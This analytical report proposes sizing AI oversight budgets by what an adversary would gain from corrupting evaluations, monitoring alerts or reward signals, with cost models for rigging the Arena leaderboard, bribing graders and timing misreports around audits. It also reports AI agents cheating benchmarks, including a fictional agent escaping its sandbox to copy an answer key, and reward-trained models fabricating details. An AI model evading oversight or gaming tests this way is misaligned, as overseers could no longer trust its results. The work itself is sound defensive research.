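# Sizing AI oversight budgets by what an adversary would gain from subverting them

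## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system can do, monitoring what it does in use, and steering what it learns in training. Developers do most of this work, and outside evaluators, government institutes and operators of public leaderboards do some of it too. Some people would gain money or power by making the results wrong, because a good score can help a developer release a model or win a customer, and a missed alert can hide a theft.

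One way to protect oversight is for the defender to estimate what an adversary would gain by corrupting a check and how cheaply they could do it, then spend on protection until the attack would cost more than it returns. The check only has to be unprofitable to break, not unbreakable, so a test that decides a billion-dollar release needs far more protection than one nobody has reason to rig.

### Evaluation, monitoring and reward

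An oversight pipeline consists of the people, data, software and procedures that produce an evaluation result, a monitoring alert or a training reward. Corrupting a pipeline means making it produce something different from what it would have produced without tampering.

An evaluation pipeline turns tests into a score or a verdict. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), for example, visitors see two replies from unnamed models and vote for the better one, and their votes produce a public ranking. An attacker can train a detector that recognises one model's replies, then vote for that model from many accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) put the price of the detector at $440, nearly the whole cost of attacking a site without defences.

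A monitoring pipeline watches AI systems at work. In the usual arrangement at frontier companies, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, separate AI models read transcripts of what the company's AI agents have done and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged transcripts and decide what to do. A reviewer who takes a bribe to mark a flagged transcript as harmless corrupts the pipeline, as does a person or machine that stops an alert from reaching the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an OpenAI report from October 2026 on the suppression of monitoring alerts.

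A reward pipeline produces the signal that a model learns from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or other models compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a "reward model" on the comparisons, and the reward model then scores the answers of the AI system in training. The system drifts towards whatever scores well. A data worker who slants the comparisons for a paying client corrupts this pipeline on purpose, but it can also go wrong with no outsider involved. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small open models against reward models that could not check facts. One of these reward models gave high scores to displays of diligence. Models trained against it learned to explain how one might look an answer up instead of answering: they left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, against 10% and 21% before that training.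 Another reward model favoured confident specifics, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes. (They had done so in 83% to 95% of probes beforehand, so here the reward mostly entrenched a bad habit.)

### Why oversight is itself a target

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight can make matters worse because the overseer is also a new place to attack. They treat oversight as though it were a computer application and apply threat modelling, a standard security exercise in which analysts diagram the system, list what needs protecting and work through the ways an attacker could get at it.

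The paper's diagram has six parts: the users, the AI system, the overseers, the software they rely on, their superiors, and an external advisory board. The overseers are attractive targets because they must be able to correct the AI system or shut it down, and so hold higher privileges than the system does. An attacker who steals an overseer's login gains those privileges, and every malicious action then looks like the work of an authorised person. The paper's running example is a clinic where AI reads retinal scans and a doctor checks the reading. The attacker sends the doctor an email that seems to come from the clinic's IT support, obtains the password for remote access, and may well reach the oversight software as well as the patients' records.

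Stolen credentials are one channel, or route by which a pipeline can be corrupted. Ditz and colleagues find others by asking what an overseer needs to be effective. Drawing on earlier work, they name four requirements: the overseer must understand the AI system, have the power to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job. An attacker can target any of these. Poisoned training data makes the system behave in ways the overseer does not expect. A flood of network traffic cuts the overseer off from the controls. Threats take away the overseer's control over their own actions. Bribes replace the intention to do the job with an intention to get paid, and a bribed overseer who can edit the log files can also hide what they did for the money.

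Ditz and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis; they carried out no attacks and attached no prices. They wrote about people who supervise systems in operation, so the analysis extends to evaluation and reward pipelines only by analogy. The analogy is close, because a bribe or a stolen password works just as well against someone who grades a test or labels training data. As a next step, they recommend estimating how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it could do. A budgeting rule instead needs the attack's cost in money and the attacker's gain, which may be far smaller or far larger than the victim's loss.

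### Who would want to corrupt it

Ditz and colleagues mention criminals who attack high-risk systems for ransom, foreign governments that target critical infrastructure, malicious insiders, and AI agents that try to evade oversight. The developer under assessment, its rivals, and speculators are also potential adversaries because they have commercial motives.

The developer has the most regular motive to subvert an evaluation, since it faces a new assessment with every model and a pass lets it sell. Arena's business shows how much rests on a single evaluation. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses Arena and that it has reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluation. That revenue is not the value of a rigged ranking, but customers would not pay that much if nobody read the results. A rival gains by pushing a competitor's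 score down.

A speculator need not have any connection to AI. A prediction-market listing on Accrue shows 18 contracts on which company would have the top model at the end of December 2025, with a total volume of $2.4 million. The Arena leaderboard determines which contracts pay out, so anyone holding one would profit from a few well-placed votes. No evidence here shows that a trader has cast such votes, but traders do behave this way in a related market. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the betting site Polymarket launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract, trading in Bitcoin itself spiked at the moment of settlement and the price then largely reversed.

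An insider is someone with legitimate access to a pipeline, such as an employee, contractor or data worker. Insiders may act for themselves, and every other adversary on the list can try to hire one.

The last possible adversary is the AI system itself. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, illustrate the problem with a fictional test, BrokenBench, that asks an AI agent to find flaws in programs inside an isolated software environment. The agent notices that the isolation is imperfect, reaches the host computer, copies the answer key and gets full marks without analysing any programs. An audit they cite found that agents could cheat on every task in some widely used real benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more cheating. It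 proves that, in its model, a system under optimisation will game any evaluation that covers only finitely many aspects of quality. Whether costs and penalties can deter such an adversary is a separate problem.

### The inequality

The rule needs seven quantities.

- G, the gain from corruption: what the adversary would receive if the corruption succeeded, in money or its equivalent.
- s, the success chance: the probability that an attempt changes the result that the adversary wants changed.
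- C, the cost of corruption: what the adversary must spend on the cheapest attack that works, before any penalty.
- p, the audit rate: the share of results or actions that someone independently checks.
- d, the detection probability: the probability that a check finds corruption that is present.
- D, the chance of being caught: p times d, where audits are the only way of being caught.
- F, the penalty: what the adversary loses if caught, such as a fine, a deposit, a contract or a job.

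An adversary who attempts the corruption expects to receive s·G, spends C whatever happens, and expects to lose D·F. Corruption is therefore unprofitable when

C + D·F > s·G.

Suppose a supplier would earn $50,000 from a false test result (G = $50,000) and an attempt works half the time (s = 0.5). The cheapest attack costs $5,000. The evaluator rechecks a quarter of its results, and a recheck catches 80% of corrupted ones, so D = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A supplier who is caught loses a contract worth $50,000. On average, the attack brings in 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000 and costs $5,000 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $15,000, for a profit of $10,000.

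If the evaluator rechecks five results in eight instead of one in four, D rises to 0.5 and the attacker's expected cost rises to $30,000. The attack then loses $5,000 on average, even though the test itself is no harder to corrupt.

More checking is only one remedy. A defender can raise the cost of the attack, raise the expected penalty, or lower the expected gain. The arithmetic shows how far each term would have to change, on its own, for the attack in the original example to only break even.

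| Term changed | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of corruption, C | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Chance of being caught, D | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Penalty, F | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain, G | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Success chance, s | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Defenders can raise C by installing better locks or by increasing the number of people an attacker would have to bribe. They can change D and F through audits, deposits and contract terms. They most easily overlook lowering G, because it involves no security measures. For example, if a release depends on four separate tests instead of one, a false result on any single test is worth less.

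The inequality is a simplification. It assumes that the adversary cares about the average outcome and not about risk, and that a caught attacker keeps the gain. If an audit would reverse the false result before anyone profits from it, s should be lower. The inequality has to hold for every adversary and every channel, because an attacker can choose the least expensive channel. It also depends on accurate estimates. If the success chance in the example were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the expected gain would be $35,000 and the attack would be profitable even with the extra audits.

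It does not include harm to the public, so a bribe of a few thousand dollars could satisfy an attacker and still put a dangerous model on the market. It also leaves out the security budget, the recurring and one-off spending meant to keep corruption unprofitable. If a defender spends $10,000 on a lock that a burglar can pick for $50, C rises by only $50.

### Where the parts come from

The proposal draws on four fields. Blockchain security, which protects shared ledgers that no central authority runs, contributes the basic comparison between the cost of corrupting a system and the profit from doing so. Research on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, offers a way to find out what an attack costs. The penalty term comes from the economics of crime and auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces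 it to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker, who treated an offence as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment, and applies the same reasoning to a model in training and an auditor that checks its answers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but leaves open the case of noisy or partial verification, which is the usual case in AI oversight. Studies of insider threats deal with people who already have access to the system.

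The general idea is common in security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to test them, describes the goal of operational security as raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. The paper applies this idea to AI products, not to the checks on them. No published work appears to state the whole rule for AI oversight, which combines the gain, the cheapest attack and the expected penalty in one budget. The most similar proposals each include some of these elements.

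The closest work in form is *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of online marketplaces where AI agents hire one another and an evaluator decides whether the work deserves payment. The survey points out that an evaluator who has put down no deposit will approve bad work for a bribe no larger than the value of the future business at risk, which can be almost nothing for a newly created account. Suppose instead that t evaluators must approve, and each has deposited a bond b that is lost with probability q after a false approval. A briber must compensate all of them for the expected loss, so bribery costs at least t·q·b and is unprofitable if b > g/(t·q), where g is the briber's gain. In the notation above, the penalty on the evaluators becomes part of the briber's C.

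For evaluations, Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a nearly direct measurement of C. They would give an AI agent a budget, say $10,000, and instruct it to cheat. If the agent spends the whole budget without breaking the test environment, they would consider the environment effectively secure. They acknowledge that this is no guarantee. The proposal also does not tie the budget to what a cheat would be worth.

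Several other schemes use deposits or audits to make dishonesty unprofitable. *OVIG* (2026) does this for companies that train AI models on a customer's behalf, provided the audits detect cheating often enough. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) does it for committees that vet add-ons for language models, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) would require benchmark participants to post collateral before joining.

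Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, come closest to the budgeting side. In their model, a defender first chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them, and an attacker then decides how hard to search. The solution includes the lowest spending at which the attacker does not bother to search. The target is again the AI system, not its overseers. Following earlier work on security investment, they also distinguish the amount that would deter an attacker from the amount a defender would find it worthwhile to spend, a distinction that matters for any such budget.

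## Estimating what an adversary would gain

The first number needed to set the budget is G, what an adversary would gain from subverting oversight. Nobody publishes it, so a defender has to work it out from what would happen differently if the oversight result were false.

### From a false result to a sum of money

A hypothetical developer has a new model awaiting a safety evaluation. The developer can release the model if it passes, but must wait six months for the next evaluation if it fails. Estimating the gain from subverting the evaluation takes four steps.

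1. Name the decision that rests on the result. Here it is the release. If the developer would release the model whatever the evaluators found, a false pass is worth nothing. If it would override a fail half the time, a false pass is worth half as much as it otherwise would be.
2. Value the change in that decision for each adversary. The developer expects to earn a profit of $5 million a month with the new model and $3 million with the old one, so release is worth $2 million a month, not $5 million. Its cloud supplier would earn an extra $500,000 a month. A rival would earn an extra $1 million a month if the model failed.
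3. Multiply by how long the change would last. Over six months, the developer gains $12 million, the supplier $3 million and the rival $6 million.
4. Add up the gains of adversaries who could act together. The developer and the supplier want the same result and could share the cost of a bribe, so a false pass is worth $15 million to them. The rival wants the opposite result, so its $6 million stands alone. An employee's release bonus adds nothing to the total because the developer pays it out of its own $12 million.

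The defender then has two values of G, $15 million for a false pass and $6 million for a false fail, and has to make both kinds of subversion unprofitable.

Duration is often the hardest of these inputs to estimate, but it is also the easiest for a defender to change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when the key assumptions behind them no longer hold. They propose this for accuracy, but expiry also reduces what an adversary would gain. A false pass that expires after a month is worth $2.5 million to the coalition instead of $15 million. The coalition could corrupt the next evaluation too, but it would have to pay for the attack again.

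A developer can gain from delaying a report even if every number in it is correct. If bad news would cost the developer $2 million a month, holding it back for three months is worth $6 million. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which outside researchers repeatedly waited for data that companies had promised them. It also lists a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. These cases don't prove bad faith, but they do show that an estimate of G should include the value of a late result as well as a false one.

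### Why popular results are bigger prizes

Each additional person who relies on a result gives an adversary another decision to influence. Brundage and colleagues say that AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable checks on developers, and recommend that governments build audits into procurement. Suppose an insurer and a government agency start relying on the evaluation in the example. If the developer passes, the insurer takes $1 million off its premium and the agency awards it a contract worth $8 million in profit. G for a false pass rises from $15 million to $24 million.

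The evaluator has done the same work for the same fee. If the fee is $300,000, G has risen from 50 to 80 times the evaluator's income from the job. A well-known evaluator can sometimes charge more, and Arena has built a large business on paid evaluation, but nothing ties an evaluator's income to G. The insurer and the agency pay the evaluator nothing, and it may not know that they use its results, just as a leaderboard operator doesn't control who bets on the rankings. A security budget fixed as a share of the evaluator's revenue will therefore tend to grow more slowly than G. It makes more sense to redo the estimate whenever an important new user starts relying on the results.

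### The Volkswagen case

The Volkswagen emissions scandal illustrates these quantities in a real fraud. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years. The software recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide.

Regulators had to decide whether to allow the cars on sale. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted in an agreed statement of facts that its diesel models could not have passed the US tests without the software. But the company could have fitted better equipment. It had licensed a cleaner system from Mercedes but cancelled the deal in 2007; the system was expensive and too bulky for its compact cars. The gain per car was therefore the profit from cheating minus the profit from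 the best honest alternative, plus any green subsidies that the false results attracted.

Suppose, for illustration, that this came to $1,000 a car. G would then be $11 billion. By June 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen $33.3 billion in penalties, settlements and buybacks, or about $3,000 a car, far more than it gained. But the fraud could still have looked profitable in advance, because with those figures cheating pays on average if the chance of being caught is below one in three. The managers may also have expected a far smaller penalty, because in 1974 Volkswagen had settled a US complaint about similar devices for $120,000.

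Volkswagen's gain was large because the cheating lasted seven years. Spread evenly over that time, $11 billion is about $1.6 billion a year. The road tests that exposed the software began with a $70,000 grant to researchers at West Virginia University, who measured three cars in 2013 and found excess emissions from two, both Volkswagens. They published in 2014, and the US regulator issued its notice of violation in September 2015. Even on a much lower estimate of the gain per car, a similar road test a few years earlier would have reduced the total gain by billions of dollars.

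Researchers on AI auditing have taken up the Volkswagen case. In an April 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of how to make safety evaluations deception-proof. Brundage and colleagues reserve the highest of their four AI Assurance Levels for audits that can rule out material deception by the company, which they say are not yet feasible.

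*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) generalises from the Volkswagen case. It defines an AI system as containing a defeat device if something in the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the system's behaviour changes on that signal without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the score. The definition separates the stated criterion, such as emissions measured in the laboratory, from the intended one, such as emissions in ordinary use. G depends on the stated criterion because that is what the adversary is rewarded for meeting. Regulators approved cars on the laboratory figure, so Volkswagen gained as much from a false figure as it would have from a true one.

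Ferrara's main commercial example is Llama-4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental chat version to the Arena leaderboard, then called LMArena, where it briefly ranked second. The version Meta released was different. The leaderboard's operators acknowledged the discrepancy within days, said that Meta had not interpreted their submission policy as they expected, and published more than 2,000 of the underlying comparisons. The voters had honestly judged a model that was not the released product. Meta benefited from second place for days, whatever it was worth per day, whereas Volkswagen sold cars on false results for years.

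### The case for sizing by loss

The best-known model of security spending starts from the defender's loss and ignores the attacker's gain. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a firm protecting one set of information. The firm's expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that an attack succeeds (the vulnerability), times the money lost if it does. Spending on security reduces the vulnerability, but each dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The firm should spend until the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

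Suppose a breach would cost $1 million, the probability of an attack is 80%, and the vulnerability is 50%. The expected loss is $400,000. Suppose also that spending $100,000 halves the vulnerability and spending $200,000 cuts it to a third of its original level, following one of the formulas Gordon and Loeb study. The first $100,000 saves $200,000. The second saves only about $67,000, less than it costs, so the firm should stop at $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss.

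Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas for how spending reduces vulnerability. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss and is usually well below that. They also found that a firm may do better protecting moderately vulnerable information than the most vulnerable, which can be too expensive to protect. Their own school, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), reports that tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed the model.

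The 37% limit does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed a case that meets all the original assumptions but in which the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve pushes that amount towards 100%. The construction starts from threats that a fixed sum of money eliminates. If $90,000 ends a threat and $45,000 only slightly reduces it, spending $45,000 makes little sense. Later work found that the limit does hold if no dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, a condition Lelarge sets out in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012).

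For oversight, the assumptions about the attacker are a bigger problem than the shape of the curve. The model covers a single period and a single threat, and the probability of an attack stays the same however much the firm spends. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, which are among the main reasons for overseeing AI. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model beyond a single period. Attacks come in bursts, old defences lose value, and the firm adjusts its spending as attacks arrive. The attackers still don't weigh gain against cost, so no amount of spending deters them.

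### What changes when the attacker can give up

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who does weigh them. The defender spends first. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make, each with the same cost c and the same chance of success s, and receives G if at least one succeeds. The attacker makes no attempt at all if

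s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G).

When an attempt costs little relative to the gain, the right-hand side is close to c/G, and the condition becomes roughly s·G ≤ c. This is the report's inequality without the penalty, derived from a model of the defender's budget.

With a prize of $100,000 and a cost of $10,000 per attempt, the attacker gives up once the chance of success falls to about 9.5%. Making each attempt less likely to succeed without reaching that point can backfire by provoking more attempts. The formulas give about 1.9 attempts at a 75% chance of success, because the first or second will probably work, and about 3.7 at 24%.

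Because deterrence stops attacks only once spending reaches a threshold, it can justify far more spending than Gordon and Loeb's limit. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker the same amount. If each attempt initially has a 79% chance of success, full deterrence costs about $90,000 by their formulas, and the defender should spend it. If the defender instead faced a single attempt that was certain to occur, the 37% limit would cap spending on the same system at about $29,000. When the initial chance of success is above roughly 80%, though, deterrence costs more than the attack would, and the defender does best to spend nothing.

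The attacker's gain therefore determines how much protection is enough, and the defender's loss determines whether that protection is worth buying. Two invented cases show why both estimates are needed.

In the first, a contractor grading a biological-weapons test makes up the last hundred grades to save two weeks' work, worth $5,000. If the model then helps someone start an epidemic, the harm could run to billions of dollars. Rechecking a sample of the grades would be enough to make this shortcut unprofitable. A budget based on the harm could run to many millions, most of which would do nothing more to deter the contractor. (It might still be needed against other adversaries, such as states that can spend more than any commercial gain would justify.)

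In the second case, two coding models are almost equally good, and a false first place on a leaderboard moves $10 million of profit from one developer to the other. Customers barely notice the difference. The leaderboard's operator loses $200,000 in business from the embarrassment. If deterrence costs $2 million, the operator has no financial reason to pay for it, but the developer that would lose the $10 million does, and might reasonably contribute. Otherwise the operator could try to reduce G, for instance by reporting a tie when two scores are close.

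Another weakness of sizing by gain is that even a small underestimate can leave the adversary with a profit. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) identified this problem for legal penalties in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*. Suppose an offender gains $1,000 and a court sets the penalty at $950 because it estimates the gain at that amount. The offender still profits by $50 and so goes ahead, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on the harm would deter the offender even if the court's estimate were some way off.

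In their example, a million people have possible gains and harms that each range from $1 to $100. If the authorities can misjudge either amount by at most $1, total welfare falls 32% below its best possible level when penalties are based on gain, but less than 1% below it when they are based on harm.

This is a good argument for a safety margin, but a weaker one for basing the whole security budget on harm, because stronger protection costs money whether or not anyone attacks, while a heavier penalty costs little to announce and nobody pays it if it deters everyone. A sensible compromise is to base penalties on harm where the law and the offender's assets allow it, and to base protection on the estimated gain plus a margin that grows with the harm. If the estimate of G in the release example could be wrong by a factor of two, and a false pass would be dangerous, the defender should plan for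 $30 million. Adversaries also have reasons to distort the estimate. Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could spread false figures for gains and losses to push the other into bad decisions.

### Several targets and one budget

A developer usually has several checks to protect and too little money to protect them all fully. Researchers study this problem with security games, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. In *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game*, Xu and Lui (2022) analyse a version in which both sides divide their effort. Each target has a single weight, which represents both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is one equilibrium, a pair of allocations that neither side would want to change alone.

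What an attacker gains by subverting AI oversight often differs from what the developer loses, and the developer needs to estimate both. Suppose a false result on test A would earn an attacker $100,000 and cost the developer $1 million, while a false result on test B would earn the attacker $200,000 and cost the developer $300,000. The developer has one audit team, which can divide its time between the tests. Assume that an audit always catches and reverses a false result, that the attacker faces no further penalty, and that the attacker knows the audit rates and can corrupt only one test.

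| Audit rate, A / B | Attacker's expected gain, A / B | Test attacked | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% / 23% | $23,000 / $154,000 | B | $231,000 |
| 33% / 67% | $67,000 / $66,000 | A | $670,000 |
| 34% / 66% | $66,000 / $68,000 | B | $102,000 |
| 40% / 60% | $60,000 / $80,000 | B | $120,000 |

The 77/23 split divides the team's time in proportion to the developer's losses, so it audits B lightly even though B is more lucrative for the attacker. The 33/67 split is roughly proportional to the attacker's gains, and the attacker slightly prefers A, the test that would hurt the developer most. Moving one percentage point of auditing from B to A sends the attacker to B and cuts the expected loss by 85%. The resulting 34/66 split is the best in the table, but a small error in the estimate of either gain could send the attacker back to A. The 40/60 split has an expected loss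 $18,000 higher and keeps the attacker away from A even if the gain there is $130,000.

In each of these rows, the attack moves to wherever the expected gain is highest, so a budget that looks sound when each check is considered separately can still fail. If a developer doubles the protection on its release test and leaves the monitoring alerts as they were, an adversary who could gain from subverting either will turn to the alerts. Some displacement is welcome, as when it moves an attacker from A to B, but the defender has to look at all the targets together to know whether the displacement it causes is welcome.

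An adversary can also shift an attack to times or people that a check doesn't cover. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, some of which an auditor checks. When the company knew the audit dates, it reported honestly on those dates and exaggerated by five percentage points on the others, and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor chose four dates at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company exaggerated in every round or guessed at the dates.

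Another simulated company cut the number of cases behind its report from 1,000 to 100. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to nearly 10, so the same exaggeration passed every regular audit. For the people the report covered, misreporting on unaudited dates, weighted by the number of people affected, was 39, compared with 400 for a company that exaggerated on the full sample. For the people left out, misreporting over all 12 rounds, weighted the same way, was 534, compared with 0. Under a rule requiring at least 500 cases, the first audit exposed the trick.

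The companies Burnat and Davidson simulated followed fixed strategies and did not pursue profit, so the simulations show where misreporting can go undetected but not how often a real company would find it worthwhile. To estimate how often, a defender would need a separate estimate of what the company would gain from misreporting on audited dates, misreporting on unaudited dates and leaving people out of the report.

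## Measuring the cost of the cheapest attack

An attacker needs only one way into an oversight pipeline, so C is the price of the cheapest channel that works. If stealing a grader's password costs $5,000, C is at most $5,000, even if breaking into the server would cost $80,000.

Suppose an evaluation has three channels and the defender is choosing what to improve.

| Defences | Stolen login | Bribed grader | Server break-in | C |
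|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ones only | $5,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $5,000 |
| Stronger server | $5,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Hardware login keys | $60,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Hardware login keys and a second grader | $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |

Strengthening the server costs money but doesn't raise C. The login keys make a stolen login twelve times as expensive, but C rises only sixfold because bribery then becomes the cheapest attack. Adding a second grader, whom the briber would also have to pay, raises C to $60,000. To raise C further, the defender has to strengthen two channels at once, and to raise it above $80,000, all three.

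An attacker will not always choose the cheapest channel. If a successful attack gains $100,000, a $5,000 attack that works one time in ten nets $5,000 on average, while a $30,000 attack that works nine times in ten nets $60,000. The defender therefore has to check the inequality for each channel, using that channel's chances of success and of being caught.

Evidence about C also tends to overestimate it. Anyone who carries out an attack for $5,000 proves that C is at most $5,000. The defender needs proof that C is at least a certain amount, which is much harder to get because there may be a cheaper channel that nobody has thought of. Searching harder, for instance by paying bounties to outsiders, reduces the overestimate but doesn't rule out a cheaper attack.

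### What it would cost to rig Arena

The Arena leaderboard is one of the few oversight pipelines for which anyone has published a cost model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a team from Google and several universities added up three terms:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + preparation.

An action is a prompt or a vote. The number of accounts an attack needs is the number of actions it requires divided by the most actions one account can perform before the site stops it, rounded up.

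The team estimated the number of actions by simulating attacks on a record of 1.67 million real votes. Lifting the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes but 45,000 actions, because the site picks at random which models a visitor sees and most actions don't involve the target model. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 actions. With no defences, one free account could perform all these actions at almost no cost, so the attacker would pay only for the preparation, which costs at most $440.

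Each defence raises a different term in the formula. The table applies the formula to the 45,000-action attack. The account prices, puzzle prices and action limits are invented, while the $440 and $2.20 figures are the team's estimates.

| Defence | Term it raises | Assumption | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | One free account | $440 |
| Login | Price per account | $5 an account, unlimited actions | $445 |
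| Login and rate limit | Accounts needed | $5 an account, 100 actions each | $2,690 |
| Login, rate limit and anomaly detection | Accounts needed | $5 an account, blocked after 20 actions | $11,690 |
| Puzzles that screen out bots | Price per action | $0.002 a puzzle | $530 |
| Rejecting reused prompts | Price per action | $2.20 a prompt | $99,000 |

A login requirement and a rate limit raise the cost of an attack more when used together, because the formula multiplies the price of an account by the number needed. A login requirement alone adds only the price of one account if that account can do everything, and a rate limit adds nothing if accounts are free.

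If Arena rejected or discounted prompts that someone had used before, an attacker would have to prepare a new one for each action, which the team estimated would cost about $2.20 per prompt. The resulting $99,000 is more than 200 times the cost of attacking an undefended site.

But that estimate is for an outside attacker. The team notes that the rule may not work when an attacker can recognise a model's replies without such preparation, and that a developer can recognise its own model far more easily than anyone else. The developer may also have the most to gain. It might pay for little beyond the accounts, so its C would not include the $99,000.

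The team also admits that stopping a rich attacker who hires real people to vote would be almost impossible. If a developer could hire them for 50 cents an action, the attack would cost $22,500, and defences that only make automated voting more expensive could not raise C above that.

In the team's tests, statistical anomaly detection could pick out careless attackers, whose votes on other models looked random. It missed attackers who followed the public ranking, because they voted like honest users. Publishing a slightly altered ranking made these attackers detectable. Larger alterations improved detection but made the ranking, which the defence is meant to protect, less accurate.

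The team only simulated attacks, so these figures are not the price of attacking the live site. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and logins and more bot tests were to follow. Its operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

### Arena since then

Arena has grown since the simulations. Botnation's *Chatbot Arena (LMArena)* (2026) reports more than 7 million votes and 360 models. All else equal, changing a model's rank takes more false votes when the model already has more votes. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, says the site may show new and leading models more often than others. If the target appeared twice as often, the attacker would need about half as many actions per vote, and the $99,000 cost would fall to about $50,000. The rules describe the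 ranking method in detail, and its code is public, but they give no figures for account checks or rate limits, so an outsider can't put current values into the formula.

A developer can also raise its Arena score without false votes, because Arena lets developers test several anonymous variants of a model before release and then release whichever scored best. If each score has a random error of about 8 points, the best of ten identical variants would score about 12 points too high on average, which is more than the 11-point gap between first and second place on 24 November 2026.

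The Decoder reported that critics of this practice wanted Arena to keep every tested variant visible and to limit how many a developer can submit at once. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes come in. Arena now labels such a score preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. That limits how long the advantage lasts, which reduces G, but the rules still allow the practice, and logins and rate limits don't prevent it.

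A developer could also submit a model tuned to please voters and release a different one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta did this with Llama 4. Arena now requires developers who list a model before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and it removes the model if it isn't. Previously, developers risked little more than embarrassment.

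### What a bettor could win

Prediction markets offer one way to estimate the gain from a false ranking. Polymarket and Kalshi run monthly contracts on which model or company will be first on Arena's text leaderboard. In mid-June 2026, Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, showed $1.96 million in volume for the single contract on whether Anthropic would be first at the end of the month. Volume across all companies had reached $22.3 million when the June market closed, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). It was $36.3 million for December 2025 and $4.2 million for October 2026.

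Nobody could have won anything like those sums, because volume counts every trade, including repeated trades of the same shares. If 1,000 shares change hands ten times at 50 cents, they add $5,000 to the volume, but the winners collect only $1,000. Volume also includes "wash trading", fake activity in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Columbia University researchers estimated it made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's activity over three years.

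Open interest, the value of the bets still outstanding, is a better guide than trading volume. CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) showed $15 million in volume on 15 June but only $819,000 in open interest. Open interest still overstates what one person could win, because someone has to take the other side of each bet and large purchases move the price. For the contract on xAI, Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of June* listed $852,405 in volume but only $46,211 in liquidity, the money available to trade against.

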